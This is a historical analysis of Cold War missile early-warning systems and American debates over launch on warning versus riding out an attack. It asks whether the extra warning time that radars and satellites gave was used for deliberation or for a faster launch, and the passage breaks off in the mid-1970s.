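# Cold War missile warning and launch on warning: did earlier warning buy time to decide?

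## What are launch on warning and ride-out, and what is being tested?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built sensors that could detect attacking nuclear missiles in flight. The first American network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), used radar to give about 15 minutes' warning from the early 1960s. A decade later, the satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), which detect the heat of a missile launch, raised that to nearly 30 minutes. A government that receives such a warning can fire its own missiles before the first enemy warhead lands (launch on warning), or absorb the attack and retaliate with the forces that survive (ride-out).

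Leaders could have used the added minutes to check whether the warning was true, or planners could have used them to get missiles launched. The historical question is which of these happened, and whether it happened in both countries. The answer has some relevance today, because people who hope faster software will give a president more time are assuming that the president gets the minutes it saves.

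### Postures and kinds of warning

Strategic warning is intelligence, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack. One sign is the dispersal of nuclear forces, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified government records. Tactical warning is sensor evidence that an attack is already on its way. A government that strikes on strategic warning is preempting, because it fires first on a judgment that the other side is about to attack. Launch on warning requires tactical warning, and an earlier National Security Archive posting placed it just short of preemption.

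American documents often use another phrase, launch under attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as carrying out the nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), after tactical warning and "prior to first impact", which is the same as launch on warning. Some people used the phrase more strictly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and critic of these arrangements, told the Archive that senior commanders holding authority delegated in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack, and that the Strategic Air Command called this delayed reaction launch under attack. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) found both phrases so encumbered that they used "employ before destruction" instead.

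Soviet and Russian categories are slightly different. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, distinguishes a first strike, a launch-on-warning strike and a retaliatory strike. A launch-on-warning strike must be decided on within minutes, while a retaliatory strike leaves time to analyse what has happened. "Deep second strike" is the Soviet name for a strategy of retaliation after ride-out. Launch from under attack, a practice of the 1980s, falls between launch on warning and deep second strike. Missiles are launched after commanders have confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil but while the attack is still going on. The English term is almost identical to the American "launch under attack", but the difference is large, because a detonation is much harder to mistake for something else than a dot on a radar screen.

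### Why the problem is about missiles in silos

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) such as the American Minuteman sits in an underground silo whose position the other side knows, so an accurate enough warhead will destroy it. Silo missiles meet all three conditions under which, according to Chambers and colleagues, a president would face pressure to use a weapon or lose it: there is warning that the weapon is under threat, it cannot be moved to safety, and it can be fired in time.

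Submarines on patrol are mostly safe because an attacker cannot find them, although submarines in port are as exposed as any building. Bombers are vulnerable at their bases, but their crews can take off on warning without committing anyone to war, because they can return if the warning is false. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Around 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the planning board of the National Security Council thought it "questionable" that doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. Two decades later, Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning made the same distinction. It required the United States to be ready to launch its "recallable" bombers on warning, but set a policy of not relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

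The pressure to launch missiles from vulnerable silos depends on how badly a government needs those missiles. Chambers and colleagues reason that if an attack threatened only a few ICBMs, the United States would still have hundreds of others, plus its bombers and submarines, and little reason to hurry. The pressure becomes serious only when the attack is massive and looks likely to succeed.

A government might still want to launch early. Launch under attack was the cheapest option considered in *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) of where to put a new ICBM. It could use existing silos, saving up to $20 billion compared with alternatives that cost roughly $40 billion. OTA also concluded that an immediate response gave up little or nothing in purely military terms, since the same targets would be available in the first minutes of a war as hours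 later.

Under launch on warning, leaders have no time between attack and response to assess intelligence, try diplomacy or signal what their retaliation is meant to do. OTA cautioned that a commander who had just absorbed a nuclear attack might not know much more than one who had not waited. But waiting for explosions removes the risk of retaliating for an attack that never took place.

### Decision time, and when there is a deadline

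A Soviet ICBM needed about half an hour to reach the American missile fields. OTA estimated that a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from near the coast would take 8 to 15 minutes to reach targets in the central United States and 5 to 10 minutes to reach coastal targets, including Washington. According to a U.S. Senate report from the same period, satellites were expected to detect the attack first, shortly after launch. Coastal radars would then detect the submarine missiles within minutes, BMEWS would detect the ICBMs several minutes after that, and another radar would detect the ICBMs near the end of their flight.

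The minutes left for a leader are whatever remains of the flight after everything else has taken its share:

*Decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − transmission − launch and fly-out*

Detection runs from the enemy's launch to the first sensor report. Assessment is the work of establishing whether the report is true, how large the attack is and where it is heading. Transmission covers the passage of an order from the National Command Authority (the president and secretary of defense, or their successors) to the launch crews, who must decode and authenticate it. Launch and fly-out lasts until the final missile has left its silo and got clear of the incoming warheads. OTA used a shorter form of this subtraction, flight time less launch time, which lumps assessment and decision together. It expected leaders to have less than 15 minutes for the choice. (Worked budgets, with their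 disagreements, come later.)

The identity gives the amount of time that earlier warning frees, but not how much of it reaches the leader. Suppose a satellite reports an attack one minute after launch, where a radar would have needed fifteen. The leader gets all fourteen extra minutes only if nothing else in the sum changes. The military might use some of them for a longer assessment or for a slower and safer launch procedure, and the opponent might take some away by moving submarines closer.

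The relevant flight time is that of the first warhead that could prevent the launch. That warhead might be on an SLBM aimed at the president, or at the communications that carry the president's order, rather than at a silo. A country could therefore have nearly 30 minutes' warning of an attack on its missiles but under ten minutes' warning of an attack on the person who decides.

The government faces a deadline only if it wants to launch its missiles before the incoming warheads land. Under ride-out, the decision to retaliate can wait for evidence, though warning still has other uses, such as getting bombers airborne and leaders to safety. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, similarly contrasts the minutes available in a case like launch on warning with the days or weeks available in some others. An essay from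 the Carnegie Endowment (2019) also traces the time pressure on an American president to the plan to respond while under attack, and proposes giving the president the option of a delayed response, called "decide under attack".

A serious objection is that ride-out may be official policy but unworkable in practice. Ford (2010), a former American arms-control official, summarises Blair's case for this in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*. Blair held that both superpowers had spent heavily on weapons that could survive an attack and too little on command systems that could. After a massive strike, plenty of submarines might survive with no working way to direct them. A leader who believed that would feel the deadline whatever the official policy was. The objection leaves the logic above intact, because the deadline still comes from wanting to launch before impact. But it adds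 a fragile command system as a reason for wanting to, and that fragility is unrelated to the quality of the warning.

### The absorption claim

This report tests the absorption claim, which is that time saved by better warning or faster assessment is used to respond sooner rather than to deliberate. The claim has a stronger and a weaker version, which are easy to confuse.

The weak version of the claim is that better warning made launch on warning possible. The strong version is that better warning also caused governments to adopt it, and left their leaders with no more time to deliberate than before.

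The weak version has long been in print. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, told a White House briefing that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. Ford comes closest to a retrospective statement. He writes that once faster missiles and then longer-range warning systems, especially satellites, began to make launch on warning possible, both countries carefully developed the capability, "at least as an option, though not necessarily as a policy". He also writes, more broadly, that the two sides had usually built their forces for use "on as rapid a basis as existing technology permitted". That leans towards the strong version, but it describes a habit and does not single out warning as the cause.

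Two scholars whom Ford discusses come close to the strong version through different arguments. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents in the American nuclear forces, argued that the command system became more tightly coupled as it gained better sensors, computers and a posture capable of launch on warning. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last on a schedule, with little slack for improvising when something goes wrong. Less slack despite earlier warning is very nearly what the strong version predicts. Blair noted that satellites added about 15 minutes to American warning of an ICBM attack, and still thought the system grew more brittle. But he attributed the pull towards launch on warning to the vulnerable command system and to war plans that required the destruction of a long list of Soviet targets. *Launch under Attack* (Steinbruner 1984) also gives a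 different cause, treating the pressure for a quick launch as a symptom of growing instability in the nuclear balance. None of these writers states the strong version outright, so it is best treated as a hypothesis rather than as anyone's doctrine.

The contrary expectation is easier to find. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that artificial intelligence in early warning could give leaders more time to decide, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) allows that automation might either shorten the time for decisions or help countries buy time. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt the gain because people would need the saved minutes to verify the machine's output. This is a related but different claim, since those minutes would go into checking rather than a faster launch.

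The weak version is close to a truism if it means only that launching on warning requires some warning, so the test is whether better warning made a difference. The weak version gains support if officials ruled out launching before impact because their sensors were too slow or unreliable, then changed their view when the sensors improved. It loses support if a government could already launch, and planned to, on 15 minutes of radar warning, or if the real obstacle was that the missiles could not be launched quickly enough until later.

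The strong version makes two claims, and either could be false on its own. The strongest evidence for the causal claim would be that planners who had been content to ride out an attack, and whose missiles faced no new danger, moved to launch on warning because satellites made it possible. Evidence that they moved because their silos or command posts had become vulnerable would count against the claim. So would a country that acquired the sensors but chose not to build its plans around them, which is why the Soviet case matters so much.

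The evidence on deliberation comes from procedures and real alarms. The strong version is supported if the minutes set aside for the leader stayed the same while warning time doubled. It is weakened if the plans gave the leader more time, or if officers facing a false alarm used the added minutes to check it and stand down.

Whether earlier warning gives a leader more time to decide also depends on what the government planned to do before its warning improved. If it already meant to launch on 15 minutes' warning and now gets 30, its leader has more time, unless the other steps that use up the warning time now take longer. If it meant to ride out an attack but decides to launch within the 30 minutes once it has them, its leader has less time. Before, the leader could wait as long as the surviving forces and communications would last, and now has only a few minutes. We therefore first need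 to establish each country's posture before its sensors improved.

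## Why did the United States not plan to launch missiles on the warning it had in the 1960s?

By the end of 1962 the United States had radars that could report a Soviet missile attack and a few silo missiles built to fire within seconds. Its civilian leaders still declined to plan on launching missiles before the first Soviet warhead landed. They thought a radar report was too weak a basis for a launch nobody could undo, and they were spending heavily on forces meant to survive an attack.

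### Fifteen minutes from the radars

The secretary of defense approved BMEWS in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union put its first satellite into orbit. Its three stations covered the Arctic approach, which Soviet missiles would take because it was the shortest route to the United States. According to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history prepared for the Pentagon, the station at Thule, Greenland, began work in September 1960, the one at Clear, Alaska, in June 1961, and the one at Fylingdales, England, in January 1964.

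Each station's radars sent fan-shaped radio beams up over the horizon. A missile crossing a beam returned an echo, and a computer used the echoes to estimate how many warheads were coming, when they would land and roughly where. The estimate went to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, and from there to screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the ICBMs.

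The radars had a range of about 3,000 miles and could not detect missiles hidden by the curve of the earth. A missile was about halfway through its flight before they could detect it, so they gave only 15 minutes' warning. The satellites discussed below were meant to detect missiles sooner by watching the launch sites from above.

BMEWS could also miss a missile on an unusually low path, one sent round by the South Pole, or one fired from a submarine off the coast. According to Wainstein and colleagues, exercises in the 1960s showed that even when the system worked, leaders would have to decide knowing only that some large number of warheads was on the way and roughly where they would land, with perhaps a crude guess at the country responsible. The system could also give false alarms. On 5 October 1960, five days after Thule began work, its radar picked up echoes from the moon and the system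 reported a possible missile attack. It predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false.

### Bombers could go first and decide later

SAC used the 15 minutes mainly to save its bombers. In the early 1960s it kept half its B-52s on 15-minute ground alert, and it could get the whole alert force into the air in as little as 11 minutes, with up to 200 aircraft taking off in the busiest minute. Under a procedure called Positive Control, which Eisenhower approved in 1958, the bombers would fly to holding points near the Arctic and come home unless they received a second order to attack (Burr 2001, *Launch on Warning*). Missile crews could use a warning only to advance their countdowns.

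For bombers, 15 minutes of warning gave a president hours to decide. The president could send them up quickly on an ambiguous report and use their flying time to find out whether it was true.

Planners seem at first to have regarded the bomber alert as a stopgap. Wainstein and colleagues write that it was to serve until SAC and the Navy had missiles that could survive an attack, after which warning was expected to matter less. But in 1968 bombers still made up more than a third of the country's major strategic delivery systems, and they still needed the radars.

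### The argument against firing missiles on a sensor report

The full text of Wiesner's briefing is more cautious about launch on warning than his remark to Eisenhower about firing missiles before they were lost. In *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age*, Wiesner (1959) expected the value of warning to change in three steps. At first it would give bombers time to take off. Later it would give crews time to prepare the early missiles, which were slow to launch. Once the United States had hardened or mobile missiles that could fire quickly, such as Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris, warning would provide only "some decision time", if anyone needed it.

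Wiesner proposed using the radar report to alert the forces and wake the officials who had to authorise a response, but not to launch. The decision to launch would have to depend on a bomb alarm, a network of sensors that would report the first nuclear explosion. He thought this practical because he expected Soviet warheads to arrive over half an hour or more, so a president could wait for the first and still launch much of the force before the rest landed. This is closer to what the Soviet Union later called launch from under attack than to launch on warning. The plan would have failed if the Soviet warheads had arrived close together.

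The Air Force accepted a bomb alarm system in February 1961. It used three optical sensors around each of 97 places, including SAC's bases and two of the BMEWS stations, to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. Wainstein and colleagues report that the system ran on public power supplies and later had outages and false alarms of its own.

A second objection was that missiles able to survive an attack did not need to be launched quickly. In June 1960 Gerard Smith, director of the State Department's policy planning staff, read an account of a briefing by General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander. Norstad wanted a proposed force of medium-range missiles in Europe to be mobile, so that it could survive an attack, and also ready to react two to five minutes after warning. Smith (1960) could not see why it had to be both. If the missiles could survive, he wrote, "they need not react quickly",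 and one of the main reasons for choosing the later type of missile had been to avoid the need for "instant reaction". His memo was about NATO missiles, but the argument applies equally to missiles in silos in Montana, as long as they can survive an attack.

The following month, the planning board objected to launching missiles on warning alone. The National Security Council's *Discussion Paper on Continental Defense* (1960) offered four other ways to protect the missiles: spreading them out, moving them around, hardening their shelters and hiding them. The board doubted that BMEWS or its successors could give warning that deserved high confidence, and thought it essential not to launch missiles on a false alarm. Like Wiesner, it wanted reliable reports of actual hits. Burr reads this as tacit support for launching under attack, in the strict sense of launching only after explosions are confirmed.

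Officials put off deciding on the doctrine. The National Security Council's *Briefing Note for the September 15 NSC Meeting* referred the matter to the president and the secretary of defense to consider whether to have it studied. By December a draft policy, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on Continental Defense* (1960), called for forces to be launched and committed in response to "attack or warning of attack", with safeguards against acting on "equivocal" information. Read literally, that would have allowed a missile launch on unequivocal warning. The draft suggests that some officials objected less to launching before impact than to relying on poor evidence, which better sensors could in principle improve.

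Some military officers shared this doubt. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, openly questioned whether the United States would ever launch missiles without "definite proof" of an attack, and he thought that proof might not come until weapons had fallen.

### McNamara's two answers

Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961. In February he told President Kennedy that the chain of command from the president to the nuclear forces was "highly vulnerable in almost every link", and that the loss of a dozen sites or fewer could remove all high-level control. According to Wainstein and colleagues, there was also no way to stop the war plan once the president sent the order. The new officials called this "spasm war". They disliked a system that pushed a president to fire everything at the first sign of attack, and wanted one that allowed him to wait, find out what had happened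 and choose among several responses.

In November 1961, however, Senator John Stennis asked McNamara whether the warning could be passed on, the order given and the weapons launched before Soviet missiles landed. McNamara replied that 15 minutes was enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and send the order. He said it was also enough to launch all the alert bombers, all the Atlas E missiles and a third of the older Atlas Ds.

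On paper this allowed launch on warning, but it probably would not have worked. The Atlas burned liquid fuel, and Burr notes that missiles of its generation could take up to 15 minutes to launch. A launch that took 15 minutes would have used up the whole warning time and left none for the conference. McNamara's timetable works only if the missiles were already fuelled and close to firing.

McNamara's other answer is better known but less well documented. During the Kennedy administration, probably around 1962, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's development of new weapons, told McNamara that satellite warning would make launch on warning possible. McNamara was reportedly furious and said the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The National Security Archive traces the story to a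 later interview with Jack Ruina, a Pentagon official who had chaired a sceptical review of the satellites. No known record from the time confirms the exchange, and nobody has found a document in which Schriever argues for launch on warning.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because Stennis asked McNamara what the forces could do, while Schriever, if Ruina remembered correctly, was proposing what they should do. The exact words of the outburst can't be relied on much, but the position fits what McNamara did at the time. Although he settled on 1,000 missiles, the figure of 10,000 shows his reasoning. He would rather have so many missiles that enough survived an attack than have to fire a smaller number before it arrived.

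### MIDAS, and why McNamara could do without it

The Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS) satellites carried infrared sensors to detect a missile's hot exhaust as it rose out of the atmosphere. Planners expected this to give about 25 minutes' warning, ten more than BMEWS. Because the satellites flew in low orbits, each was over the Soviet Union only part of the time, so the system needed many. According to Richelson's *Space-Based Early Warning* (2007), a January 1959 plan called for 20 satellites at an altitude of 1,000 miles, and a revision later that year called for 12 at 2,000 miles.

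The early MIDAS flights went badly. The first satellite, in February 1960, never separated from its booster and fell into the Atlantic. The second reached orbit that May, but its communications link soon failed. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, scientists also worried that sunlight reflected from clouds might register on an infrared sensor as a missile and cause false alarms. Ruina's group concluded in November 1961 that nobody could predict whether a useful version of MIDAS would exist within ten years.

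On 6 August 1962 McNamara ruled against the Air Force's plans to deploy MIDAS. He thought it too expensive and partly a duplicate of other systems. He also argued, as Smith had, that hardening the missile silos made early warning less important, because ten more minutes' notice was of little use if the missiles could survive an attack.

A week later, Schriever disputed both the engineering and the strategy in a letter, *DOD Program Change (4.4.040) on MIDAS (239A)* (1962). He wrote that the exhaust of Atlas and Titan I missiles was at least ten times brighter than the sensors needed, and that data from orbit showed very little interference from clouds. He also argued that MIDAS could show which country had fired, and that an attacker would find it hard to fool two sensors that worked on different principles. He said that warning no one could doubt would help deter an attack, and that extra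 minutes would help protect civilians. He did not give launch on warning as a reason. He may have left it out because he knew what McNamara thought of it, but the letter is not evidence that the Air Force wanted MIDAS for that purpose.

Flight tests eventually showed that Schriever was largely right. A launch failed in December 1962, and eleven days later McNamara's deputy again refused to make the system operational. In May 1963 a MIDAS satellite worked long enough to detect nine missile launches, and another succeeded in July. The Pentagon still did not deploy the system. Richelson attributes this to cost and to unsettled questions about what else such a satellite should be able to do. A history published by the U.S. Space Force adds that the Soviet missile force had turned out to be much smaller than expected, while American missiles were becoming harder to destroy. Further test flights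 in 1966 led to DSP, whose first satellites went up only in the 1970s.

The government took seven years after the sensor's success in 1963 to launch an operational satellite. Engineering and budgeting explain part of that delay, but the government would probably have moved faster if the lack of a sensor had been all that kept it from planning to launch on warning.

Hardened silos looked like enough protection because the Soviet Union seemed to have too few missiles to attack many of them. The planning board had estimated how many Soviet missiles it would take to be 90 per cent sure of subjecting a hardened target to a blast pressure of 100 pounds per square inch. The figure was 33 with the best Soviet missile of January 1960, 8 with the best expected by mid-1963, and 4 with one that might appear between 1965 and 1970. In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union was thought to have about 75 ICBMs,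 enough for nine silos at eight missiles each. But the same estimates show that the protection would weaken as Soviet accuracy improved, and they did not account for missiles that could carry several warheads.

### Minuteman and "fire on warning"

Minuteman removed the delay that had made McNamara's reply to Stennis doubtful, because its solid fuel stayed in the missile ready for use. SAC began placing the first Minuteman missiles in silos in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis. On 26 October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that all 20 missiles in the first group could be launched in 30 seconds once the group was on normal alert, but that safety arrangements meant a launch would take hours for the moment. The National Security Archive notes that the missiles could in fact have been fired immediately.

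The launch time in the decision-time equation had fallen from as much as 15 minutes to well under one, not counting the time needed to send and authenticate the order. It was now at least physically possible for a president to act on 15 minutes of radar warning. Slow launch preparations could no longer explain why the United States did not plan to launch on warning.

The Air Force had wanted Minuteman's speed because SAC hoped to destroy Soviet forces before they could be used. The missile's main targets were some 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations. Planners allowed an average of 1.67 missiles for each target because some would fail, which required about 1,000 missiles. Speed is useful in a first strike or a prompt reply to a partial attack, neither of which requires firing on a radar signal. But it also gave the United States one of the main capabilities needed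 for launch on warning, even though the country had not chosen that posture.

Launch on warning was a familiar idea by 1967, when Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's closest analysts, argued that American forces already gave Soviet leaders plenty to worry about, including "launch-on-warning tactics." Soviet leaders could not be sure that American missiles would still be in their silos when Soviet warheads arrived. That uncertainty helped deterrence whether or not Washington intended to launch on warning, so even opponents of the policy had a reason not to rule it out too publicly.

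In 1968, SAC's planners considered how to counter a pindown attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos until ICBMs arrived to destroy them. Hardened silos would not solve the problem, because a missile might survive and still be unable to launch. BMEWS would be of little help, since it had not been designed to detect missiles fired from submarines. The planners concluded that "fire on warning" was the best military answer but was "politically unacceptable". The excerpts from SAC's history do not explain why they thought it unacceptable. The National Security Archive suggests that the policy would have reduced the president's control over the decision.

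The planners hoped the objection would fade. New warning systems might help, and so might "streamlined national command authority procedures", presumably meaning a quicker way to get a decision from the president. SAC would also have to change its safety rules and crew checklists so that the missiles could leave sooner. This is the closest the planners came in the 1960s to making the absorption claim in their own words. They expected better warning to make a faster launch acceptable, and they wanted the decision shortened to match. But a new threat to their missiles had prompted their thinking, and they reached their conclusion before the better sensors existed.

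### How firm was the refusal?

The evidence that the United States refused to launch on warning comes mostly from civilians, and the military files for these years are thin. SAC might have been readier to do so than the secretary of defense knew. Its 1968 judgement is therefore valuable, because SAC wanted the posture. If its planners thought launching on warning politically unacceptable, it was probably not already the working plan. The war plan also contained an option to attack first on strategic warning, which McNamara's objection to trusting radar did not remove, so the United States was not committed to striking only after being hit.

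Blair objects that a government might be unable to ride out an attack, whatever its policy, and the American experience in the 1960s partly supports him. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that the country could not hold back part of its forces without a command system that would survive an attack, which it lacked, and that a full response was the only feasible one. The administration tried to fix the command system, and by June 1963 SAC had 17 airborne command posts and 36 relay aircraft to pass on orders if its ground headquarters were destroyed. Wainstein and colleagues judge that the harder problem, keeping a president or lawful successor alive and in contact, was never solved.

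Even so, the policy affected how the warning time was meant to be used. The bombers needed it immediately. For the missiles, McNamara and his colleagues wanted to use it to work out what kind of attack was under way, and nobody in charge had yet committed it to launching them. Identifying the kind of attack was the main appeal of satellite warning throughout the decade.

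## How did launch on warning enter the American war plan between 1969 and 1981?

In 1968 SAC's planners called firing on warning politically unacceptable. On 1 October 1979 it entered the SIOP as an option named launch under attack. Between those dates the United States put up satellites that nearly doubled its warning time for a Soviet ICBM attack. Yet the officials who debated the option worried mostly about whether Minuteman missiles could survive in their silos.

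### What the new sensors could detect

A DSP satellite carries an infrared sensor aimed at the earth. The exhaust of a rising missile is much hotter than the ground or cloud below it, so it appears as a bright point that moves as the missile climbs. The satellites flew at the altitude where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the earth, so each could watch the same region continuously, which the low-flying MIDAS satellites could not do.

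The first operational early-warning satellite reached orbit in 1971. A satellite looks down on the launch site, so it can detect a missile within minutes of ignition, whereas BMEWS had to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon. According to Wainstein and colleagues, this raised the potential warning from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. Satellites could also detect the submarine-launched and southern-route missiles that BMEWS missed. But a missile's engine burns for only the first few minutes of flight, and after that the sensor has little heat to follow, so satellites were better at detecting a launch than at showing where the warheads would land.

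The Air Force also had an over-the-horizon radar, known as 440-L, that detected missile launches. Four transmitters in the Far East sent continuous radio signals across the Soviet Union and China to five receivers in Europe. The signals bounced between the ground and the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. A missile climbing through that layer with its engine burning disturbed the signals, and the receivers picked up the change five to seven minutes after launch. In 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM tests. It was in service from 1968 to 1974. Nuclear explosions could black it out for a day or more, so commanders could count on it for the first report of an attack but little after that.

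Neither system could show precisely which targets an attack threatened. Officials hoped to learn that from Perimeter Acquisition Radars, which the government was building for Safeguard, President Nixon's plan to defend Minuteman silos with anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). Such a radar, placed along the route of incoming ICBMs, would count the warheads and use their paths to calculate where they had come from and where they would land.

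Around 1970 the purpose of missile warning was still to get SAC's bombers off the ground, according to Wainstein and colleagues. Nobody effectively correlated the reports from different sensors, so leaders could not expect a single clear picture of an attack. In July 1970 a panel Nixon had appointed to review the Pentagon also thought it might be that, without confirmed nuclear explosions, "no President could be sure" that an attack was under way or that retaliation was justified.

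### The White House argues against it

In the spring of 1969 two senators who opposed Safeguard, J. William Fulbright and Albert Gore Sr., said that launching the missiles on warning would protect them better than ABMs would. Nixon wanted his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to answer them by talking to prominent newspaper columnists. Lynn, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, supplied the arguments in *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue* (1969).

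Half of the first reports from the over-the-horizon radar were false, and after ten more minutes of processing, a tenth still were. BMEWS produced 40 to 50 false reports a year. The new satellite, not yet in service, might produce one a year.

440-L could detect 94 per cent of Soviet tests and still be wrong in half of its first reports, because it also reacted to things that were not launches. The more important limit was the ten minutes of extra processing needed to make its reports fairly reliable. Since detection took five to seven minutes, a fairly reliable report came 15 to 17 minutes after launch, which is roughly when BMEWS would have reported anyway.

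Lynn's figures are probably honest internal estimates, though the one for the satellite was only a forecast. He was arguing a case and had an interest in making the sensors look bad. But the figures were in a paragraph marked top secret, which Kissinger could hardly have shared with the press, and the satellite figure weakened the White House's case.

False alarms were only one objection to launching on warning. The paper argued that even with foolproof sensors, no president could launch without finding out as fully as possible how many missiles were coming, who had fired them, where they would land, whether the attack was deliberate and what response would suit it. Safeguard would let the president act without starting a nuclear war, since an interceptor launched by mistake could not reach Russia or China. Better sensors could help determine the size, origin and targets of an attack, but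 not whether it was deliberate.

Industry was soon more confident. In a study published by the National Security Archive, the contractor McDonnell Douglas judged the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system "negligible", and the chance of two systems that measured different things reporting the same false attack at the same time "infinitesimal". The second estimate assumes that the systems fail independently, which they would not do if the fault lay in a computer or display that handled reports from both, as in the NORAD false alarm of November 1979.

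### Fear for the silos

The Soviet Union was meanwhile acquiring the means to attack Minuteman. Its largest ICBM, the SS-9, could carry a very heavy load, and American officials expected it to get multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile hit several targets. In January 1970, Deputy Secretary of Defense Packard (1970) counted enough Soviet missiles to destroy over 900 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles if Moscow aimed them all at Minuteman. He also expected that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could cut the time for warning and decision to five or six minutes.

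Officials disagreed about when the danger would arrive. At a 1971 meeting of a White House defence committee, according to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon expected it by the middle of the decade. The intelligence agencies expected it later, with the date depending on when the SS-9 got accurate MIRVs. By the mid-1970s the threat seemed real. According to the Department of Defense's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a couple of hundred accurate missiles with large MIRVs could have wiped out the American missiles best able to destroy Soviet ICBMs.

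In October 1970, Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), considered what the United States could do if the Soviets became able to destroy its missile silos. He saw three options: build a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. Satellites might make launch on warning feasible, but Nitze had no enthusiasm for it. He thought it had always been contrary to American policy and would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. Yet he also thought the United States might "be forced" into it if Minuteman's vulnerability became even theoretically possible.

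Others came to launch on warning through arms control. In January 1971 Weiss (1971), a State Department intelligence official, argued in *Your Memorandum on Launch-on-Warning* that people were exaggerating the threat to Minuteman. He feared that defending the silos with ABMs would wreck the chance of a SALT agreement. He reasoned that Minuteman could be launched before Soviet missiles arrived, and that Soviet leaders knew it. Even if they thought an American launch unlikely, he argued, the consequences would be so bad that a small possibility should deter them.

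Leon Sloss, the official Weiss was replying to, had doubted that the threat was believable. He argued that the United States might or might not launch everything in response to a handful of missiles, and that the Soviets could be tempted to test how many they could fire before it reacted. Weiss thought no government would experiment with nuclear weapons in this way.

Frank Perez, one of Weiss's staff, worked out how a launch on warning might proceed. The over-the-horizon radar and the satellite would report a mass launch as it happened. Perimeter Acquisition Radars would then determine the size, origin and targets of the attack, and the president would decide whether to launch all of Minuteman, part of it or none. Perez suggested reserving 200 or 300 missiles for military targets away from cities, such as isolated bomber bases and weapons depots, while the rest of the force rode out the attack.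 He said he was not advocating a launch-on-warning policy, only asking for a calmer look at one. He thought that having the equipment would be enough to deter an attack.

Identifying the type of attack would take up most of the time the satellite gained. Perez expected this to last until 15 or 20 minutes after the Soviet launch, which left 10 or 15 minutes to decide, send the order and launch the missiles. A few days earlier, at a meeting of the government's advisory committee on arms control, a naval officer had said that a president might have "about 20 minutes" to decide.

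One weak point in Perez's scheme is that the Soviets could destroy the radars first. He replied that this would itself alert the United States, which could then launch on the reports of the satellite and 440-L. This lowered his own standard of evidence, since he had just said that those reports were not enough and that the president needed "absolute assurance" about the size of the attack.

The other is his assumption that a Soviet attack would almost certainly come in a period of extreme tension, when the president and his advisers would already be alert. Nitze's objection was about those same periods. People who expect an attack react faster to a warning, but they are also more likely to believe a false one.

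Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force and a member of the SALT delegation, told Kissinger that an attack on the silos would be "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition if the Soviets knew that the United States could launch on "unambiguous" warning. Brown conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic", but thought the country could achieve the capability fairly easily by the mid-1970s. He did not go so far as to recommend it as doctrine. K. Wayne Smith, who directed program analysis for Kissinger's staff, objected that in a crisis it might encourage one side or the other to act rashly.

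Publicly the administration still disowned the idea. After Soviet negotiators raised the subject, Gerard Smith, now head of the SALT delegation, quoted to them in May 1970 the defense secretary's hope that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. Smith admitted privately that Soviet uncertainty on the point might have "some deterrent value", but thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand American policy. In August 1972 Senator Brooke, who opposed building weapons to threaten Soviet silos, warned in *Senator Brooke's Letter* (1972) that if either country threatened the other's deterrent, the pressure to compensate could lead to "such hazardous policies" as launch on warning.

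### From irresponsible to useful

In 1975 Carl Builder and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that did much of the Air Force's strategic analysis, tried to define a more careful version of launch on warning. The National Security Archive describes their proposal as "launch under attack assessment", a name they chose because they wanted better evidence than a satellite warning. Someone would have to decide in advance how large an attack must be before a president considered launching, and how sure of it the president must be. They asked whether that level of certainty should require confirmed reports of Soviet warheads exploding on American soil. They also wanted American missiles aimed at targets other than Soviet silos that would already be empty.

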